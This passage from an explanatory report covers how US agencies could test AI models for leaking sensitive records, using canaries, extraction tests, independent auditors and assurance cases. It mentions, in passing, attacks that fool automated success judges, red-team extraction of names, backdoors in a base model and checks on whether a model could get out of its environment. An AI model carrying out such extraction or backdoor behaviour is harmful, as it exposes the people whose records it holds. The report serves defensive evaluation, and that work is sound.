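- Letting test questions into the training data. When the researchers put 20% of the test examples into the fine-tuning data, the model's score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model looked more capable because it had already processed some of the answers.
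- Cutting off long inputs. About 49% of the vulnerable pieces of code in one case study were too long for a model that reads 512 tokens at a time. A leak detector with the same limit would miss a name on the last page of a report.

Automated judges are another weak point. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could fool the software meant to decide whether the attacks had worked, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand. An agency could do the same for every apparent leak and for a random sample of the answers its software had cleared.

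Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from passing only because its developer prepared it for those questions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST opened a testbed in July 2026 that measures models on data their developers cannot get in advance. The equivalent precaution for leakage tests is to hide from the developer which records are canaries.

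### Who runs the tests

The Pentagon tests the systems around a model before staff can use it on GenAI.mil. A former defence official told Tucker that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out, a process the official called "arduous". Neither Tucker nor Military Times mentions a test of what the model has memorised. Such a test would matter only if someone had trained the model on government records. OpenAI says it does not use data from the portal to train its public or commercial models.

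NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests the most capable models and their safeguards. It was called CAISI until the president's order on terminology. In October, the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark developed through a partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry-related risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Because a benchmark like this tests what a model can do in chemistry, it would not detect a veteran's diagnosis in the model's weights.

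CAISI is also poorly placed to act as an independent judge. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or bury the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

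Outside testing would be difficult at any agency because a tester has to know a secret to recognise a real leak, and few skilled red-teamers have clearances for the most restricted compartments. Canaries help, since people without clearance can write them and design the attacks. Cleared staff would still have to run the tests, because any answer from a top secret model could contain real classified information.

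The test results need protecting too, because a list of prompts that made the model reveal names would show a spy how to extract them. GAO found no specific advice on this problem in the White House's guidance. The agency can keep the full results at the model's classification level and give a wider group only the number of leaks and the kind of data involved. An adversary who saw even that summary could learn that the model is worth attacking.

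The developer knows the model best and should run its own tests, but it wants the sale. The office that ordered the model is not neutral either, because it has usually promised results to its superiors. The October practices recommend independent external auditors. For a classified model, the auditors could be a cleared team from another agency that has access to the weights, reports directly to the authorising official and loses nothing if the official refuses approval.

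### From passed tests to an argued case

A long list of passed tests can hide a gap. VA's contractor might report 10,000 successful checks of whether the letter-writing model reveals diagnoses when asked directly, without having tested what a thief could do with the weights. An assurance case, which is a written argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each, would make the gap visible.

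The main claim for VA's model might be that nobody will learn a veteran's diagnosis from it without permission. This would depend on at least four smaller claims:

1. The model has memorised few diagnoses. The evidence would come from canaries and extraction tests, on the assumption that real diagnoses are no easier to extract than the canaries.
2. Only authorised clerks can question it. The evidence would come from tests of the login system and of stolen or expired accounts.
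3. A clerk who tries to extract records will be caught quickly. The evidence would be a drill in which a tester makes the attempt without warning the security staff.
4. Nobody can copy the weights unnoticed. The evidence would come from attacks on the servers and backups.

A reviewer can then challenge each step of the argument. For example, if each canary appeared only once but some veterans' diagnoses appear in 30 letters, the first claim fails even though the model passed every canary test.

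The case also has to address risks that no test can rule out, such as a backdoor in VA's base model. VA could argue that a backdoor would do little harm, because the model cannot send anything out and a clerk reads every letter before posting it. That argument would be much weaker for a model that summarises thousands of intelligence reports, because nobody reads all the originals to check what it left out.

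British regulators have required such cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method can fail when the people writing a case treat it as paperwork. A 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and its crew of 14 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An agency should therefore give the case to a reviewer whose job is to find the weakest claim.

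An assurance case is especially useful when the model changes, because it shows the agency which tests to repeat. New training data, for example, could undermine the evidence on memorisation but leave the login tests valid. Every new version needs its own leak test, because results from 3,000 questions put to the old model are not evidence about the new one. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that a leaky one will pass by chance. If an agency tested 20 versions that each leaked in 0.1% of answers, using 3,000 questions per version, it could expect about one to pass without a leak.
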